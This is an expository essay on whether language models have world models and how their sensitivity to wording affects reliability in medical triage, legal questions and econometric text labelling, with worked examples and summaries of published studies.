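The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2025 that language models lack stable internal models of the world that they keep up to date. He pointed out that language models could state the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. Yann LeCun left Meta that November, arguing that large language models would reach a dead end, and co-founded a company to build world models of the physical world. Zidan and colleagues summarise the general objection that language models work with text, which contains much less detail than the physical world. The objection is also that these models have no lasting record of the world's state, limited causal reasoning and trouble with long plans. Zidan and colleagues link these limitations to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and language are easier for machines than the perception and movement that animals manage effortlessly.

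Parts of this case are out of date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, so difficulty with long tasks is no longer a general objection, at least where software can check the parts. A model can also keep a lasting record of the state by writing it down.

The sceptics have a stronger argument when they point to uneven performance. GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas for a new algorithm that settled a decades-old question about networks, according to the researchers who published it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, usually failed to identify an altered physical law in a simulated room when its only instruction was to explore. The mathematical question was already stated precisely, whereas in the room the model had to detect that something was wrong. That should be easier for a system that constantly compares its observations with its predictions. Marcus could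 fairly say that this ability to detect anomalies is what he finds missing. But GPT-6 Astra did sometimes succeed, so the evidence fits an unreliable ability better than a complete lack of one.

The simulator results partly support LeCun. Small language models became almost perfect simulators of two environments through ordinary token prediction, which counts against the idea that token prediction cannot produce a simulator. But they needed tens of thousands of records of actions and results, consistent with the idea that reading ordinary text is not enough. Huang and colleagues' deleted products also illustrate his complaint that a system can waste effort reproducing details that don't matter. His own designs instead predict an abstract summary of the next state.

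LeCun's central claim is about the physical world, which neither proofs nor text games test. In a text game, somebody has already decided which facts matter and put them into words, such as that a drawer is closed. A robot has to extract those facts from camera images and predict how hard to pull. One informative experiment would be to train a token-predicting model and one of LeCun's designs on the same recordings of physical actions. If they predicted new actions equally well, the weakness of today's language models in this area would probably come from their training data and not from token prediction itself.

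## What this means for high-stakes uses

A clinic that uses a language model to sort patients' messages needs the model to be right about patients it was never tested on. Kunievsky and Evans consider world models central to judging whether a language model is reliable enough for uses like this. They base this view on an argument about how far test results carry over to new cases.

### From a test score to a new patient

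Suppose a triage tool, which decides how urgently each patient needs care, handles 1,000 test messages without a mistake. We can then be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only for messages from the same source. If one message in 2,000 describes a certain rare drug reaction, there is a 61 percent chance that the test contained none. A clinic that receives 100,000 messages a year will get about 50 messages describing that reaction.

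To expect good results on those 50, we need some reason to think that success on the test carries over to them. We would have a reason if the tool works out the relevant state, which here means the medical facts that determine what the patient needs. Such a tool should treat two messages alike if they describe the same condition in different words, and it can combine familiar facts in ways that didn't appear in the test. If a tool relies on surface patterns, we have reason to trust it only with messages that resemble the tested ones.

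A tool that tracks the state should fail less often on new cases. Its failures should also be more predictable, because they come from particular gaps in its medical knowledge that doctors can look for.

### Two triage tools

Predictable failures can matter more than a small gain in accuracy. Suppose two tools each make 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 messages, 60 of which come from patients who take blood thinners. Tool A gets 40 of those 60 wrong, perhaps because it doesn't connect these drugs with the danger of a minor head injury. Tool B's mistakes depend on wording. About 5 percent of the ways to describe any given problem lead to the wrong advice.

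| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 1,000 messages | 50 | 50 |
| Mistakes among the 60 patients on blood thinners | 40 | about 3 |
| Mistakes left if a nurse handles those 60 | 10 in 940 (1.1%) | about 47 in 940 (5%) |
| Messages a nurse must read to catch 40 mistakes | 60 | about 800 |

The clinic can work around tool A's weakness by using its medication records to send those 60 patients to a nurse. But it can't tell from its records which messages tool B will get wrong, so the nurse would have to read most of the messages.

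Safety depends on whether the clinic can recognise the risky messages in advance. If tool B failed only on messages in capital letters, simple software could pick them out. Tool A has an advantage only once somebody has found the pattern in its failures. Until then, it is much more dangerous than tool B for patients on blood thinners, because it gives two thirds of them bad advice.

### Typos and tone in patient messages

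Real models have shown some of tool B's behaviour. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, on 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. It changed each message in nine ways: adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks; putting everything in capitals or in lower case; making the tone more dramatic or less certain; and swapping or removing the patient's gender.

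The smaller Llama model then read all four models' answers, including its own, and recorded whether each advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or use other clinical resources. Each model answered every message three times, so Gourabathina and colleagues could subtract the variation that occurs even when the message stays the same.

All nine changes to the text altered the advice about managing at home. Capital letters raised the share of answers that changed to 5.4 percentage points above normal variation, and a dramatic tone raised it to 12.9 points above. Some of the changed answers were dangerous. The share of cases in which a model wrongly switched to advising home care rose by 1.8 points with typos and 5.9 points with a dramatic tone.

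Yet overall accuracy did not change. This can happen if, out of every hundred patients, five more wrongly stay at home and five fewer make an unnecessary trip to a clinic. Both mistakes count equally towards accuracy, but a patient who wrongly stays at home could die.

The result for dramatic language is the least certain. The smaller Llama model also wrote those versions, which were 10 to 15 percent longer than the originals, so it may have altered some of the medical content. A dramatic description can also be real evidence about how the patient feels. Typos and extra spaces are a cleaner test, because a simple program inserted them and could not have added a symptom. Typos still changed the advice about home care by 7.0 points, and extra spaces changed it by 6.4 points.

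In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases written by clinicians, in some versions by questioning a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points with each of seven changes. All four models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but a clinic could repeat the experiment on any model it plans to use.

### Questions of law

In law, people can also exploit sensitivity to wording, because each side in a dispute would like to choose the question's wording. In one US case, the court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of a trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning, reasoning that they had learned from a vast range of everyday writing.

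Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 insurance disputes. They asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways. These included asking whether the person was covered, reversing the order of "yes" and "no", and asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered. In only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute did the model give the same verdict all nine times.

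That standard is strict, because one of the forms was a double negative, which people also find hard. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 disputes. But a lawyer could try several forms and present the one that helped the client.

A model can change its answer even when the question is worded identically. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. All three sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with sampling randomness set as low as possible.

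Newer models seem to answer more consistently, but their answers aren't necessarily right. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which GPT-5, when it reasoned step by step, was fairly stable across different forms of the question but still matched people's judgments poorly. In one case put to GPT-4, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and she claims on her insurance for "escape of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 percent of people did. If a model gave that answer to every form of the question, a judge who checked only for consistency would be more inclined to trust it.

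*Judge AI* (2026) first tested GPT-4o, then repeated the experiment on several of the most advanced models available. The newer models still decided cases more like students than like professional judges.

A good legal test must also check that the answer changes when it should. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, built from 8,000 short descriptions of Chinese criminal cases. The verdict should change if intent is replaced with negligence, but not if only the defendant's wealth or education changes. The paper reports that current models often react to irrelevant details and confuse similar offences.

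One of Chen and colleagues' measures gives credit for any change of answer after a relevant edit. If the edit makes an intentional killing negligent, a model that switches from murder to theft would get full credit. They therefore also check whether the model chose the right statute, and anyone using such a test should do the same.

### Who bears the errors

When a model's answers depend on wording, people who write differently get different advice about the same problem. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typos and extra spaces partly to represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers. They also cite research in which language models associated African American English with stereotypes, which could affect the care its speakers receive.

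The researchers found that, under most of the changes, the models were more likely to drop a recommendation to see a clinician for women than for men, including when the patient needed to see one. They then removed every mention of gender, asked each model to guess it, and found similar gaps when they grouped patients by the model's guess. Deleting gender from a patient's record may therefore not prevent unequal treatment, because other details in the text can suggest the patient's gender.

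Tests can miss such problems if experts wrote the questions. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks consist of questions that lawyers have tidied up. Yet about three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve someone without a lawyer. In one experiment they cite, laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges rated the laypeople's claims lower on average.

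Lou and Shin added typos or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 law exam questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. They offer this only as an illustration. Even their mildest version had a typo every four words, far more than most people make, and stronger models were available.

People without legal training may also leave out something important, and a world model cannot supply it. However well a model understands housing law, it can't determine when a tenant received an eviction notice if the tenant doesn't mention the date. It has to detect that the date is missing and request it. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models silently compensated for missing details 41 percent of the time. In another, training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer questions they couldn't answer.

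An average score can easily hide a higher error rate among a minority. Suppose a model makes mistakes with 10 percent of patients whose writing is unusual and 5 percent of all other patients. If one patient in ten has unusual writing, the overall error rate is 5.5 percent.

### Checking a model against human labels

Researchers in economics and finance face a similar problem when they use a language model to label thousands of texts and then look for patterns in the labels. In *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) had five OpenAI models label 2019 financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company, using nine prompts with each model. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's later share price.

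The choice of model and prompt could reverse the result. For good news and ten-day returns, the estimated coefficient was −1.58 at the 5th percentile of the combinations and 1.19 at the 95th. These coefficients are hard to interpret because the calculation also combined each label with the model's own rating of how big the news was. In a simpler study of bills in the US Congress, the size of the estimates still varied a lot, but only one of 15 relationships clearly changed sign between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

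High accuracy doesn't protect against this. Suppose we use a model to compare how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress introduce health bills. Each party introduces half of all bills, and 15 percent of each party's bills are about health. The model labels every Republican bill correctly but wrongly labels 4 percent of Democratic bills as health bills. It is right 98 percent of the time, yet it puts the Democratic share at 19 percent, a false gap of 4 points. If the same number of these errors had been split evenly between the parties, there would be no gap.

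In general, if β* is the true relationship with some feature, such as the sponsor's party, the model's labels give

β = β* + λ

where λ measures how the model's errors vary with that feature. Ludwig and colleagues argue that we cannot assume λ is zero, because language models make mistakes in ways that people don't expect. They cite the Manhattan and orbit experiments as evidence that the errors may not be random noise around a good world model. The later discovery of an accurate map inside one of the Manhattan networks weakens that example but not the argument, since a model with a good map can still make more mistakes on some kinds of case than on others.

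Their solution is a validation sample, a random selection of the texts that experts label. The researchers use these labels to estimate λ and subtract the estimate from β. In the example, the experts would find that the model labels 4 percent too many Democratic bills as health bills, and subtracting this would remove the false gap.

To test the method, Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills and used human labels for 250 bills in each. They then calculated 95 percent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95 percent of samples. The table shows how often the intervals did. The "poor case" is the 5th percentile across combinations of prompt, policy topic and feature of the bill.

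| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, poor case | Corrected, median | Corrected, poor case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's labels were still useful.

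This correction works for averages and relationships across many texts, not for individual decisions. A hospital could use a validation sample to learn that its tool underestimates the urgency of 4 percent of messages, but it would not know which patients sent them. With enough labelled cases, it could also learn which groups of patients the tool fails most often.

### Reliability without a world model

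A tool can be reliable without a world model if its task is narrow enough. For example, a pharmacy program that looks up interactions between 50 common drugs in a table that pharmacists have checked doesn't need a model of how the drugs work, as long as it recognises their names and refuses every question about other drugs.

Another way is to give part of the work to software that follows explicit rules. Chen and colleagues built a system called LexGuard, in which one language model agent argues for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts from the case and proposes statutes that might apply. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then tests whether the facts satisfy each statute. Chen and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and made the system less sensitive to irrelevant changes. But the solver doesn't check whether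 the extracted facts are right, so if an agent records a careless act as intentional, the solver will apply the wrong law.

Repeated sampling could help tool B more than tool A. Suppose the clinic asks tool B about each patient in three different wordings and takes the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, the error rate falls from 5 percent to

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

That is lower than the 1.1 percent that remains for tool A after the clinic excludes patients on blood thinners. Voting would hardly help tool A with those patients, because it gives them the same bad advice however the question is worded. Unpredictable errors are therefore not always worse than predictable ones, provided they are independent.

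Using several models instead of several wordings may not make the errors independent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules left a point open, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models graded in line with, or close to, the reading most of the examiners preferred. A vote among the models would have shown near agreement where the examiners were divided.

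Human review can catch errors of either kind if the reviewer has enough time and knowledge. Lou and Shin note that people without lawyers are more likely to confuse a model and less able to notice when it is wrong. Experts also miss errors; in April 2026, a leading law firm admitted that AI had introduced errors into one of its court filings.

A good world model is also not enough if the system loses track of the current situation. The Manhattan network that had an accurate street map still made illegal turns when it lost track of its position on long trips. A triage tool with excellent medical knowledge could fail in the same way if, halfway through a long conversation, it lost track of which drugs the patient had stopped taking.

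### What a deployer can measure

A clinic can learn a good deal about a model without access to its activations. It can start with a random sample of its own recent messages and have clinicians decide on the right advice for each. The messages should be new or confidential, because a model may have memorised public ones. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills, and it completed 344 of them word for word.

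The clinic should then count mistakes separately for each important patient group and each level of danger. Random sampling alone won't include enough patients from small groups. A sample of 250 would include about 15 patients on blood thinners if they made up 6 percent of all patients, but only one or two from a group that made up half a percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of dangerous mistakes in a group is below 1 percent, the clinic needs to check about 300 cases from that group and find no such mistakes.

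The clinic can also edit the messages and see whether the advice changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that does this for language models that grade answers. Some of its edits, such as a new layout or a paraphrase, should not change the grade, while others should. For triage, one pair of messages might differ only in spelling and another only in whether the patient takes a blood thinner. The clinic should also send some messages twice without changes, to measure how much the advice varies by chance.

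It would have to repeat these checks regularly. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no changes to the model.

A tool with a good consistency score still needs to be compared with clinicians' decisions, because rewording cannot expose a mistake that stays the same in every wording, such as tool A's mistake about blood thinners. If many clinics used tool A, they would all give patients on blood thinners the same bad advice. A good consistency score also doesn't show that the tool will work for patients unlike those in the test.
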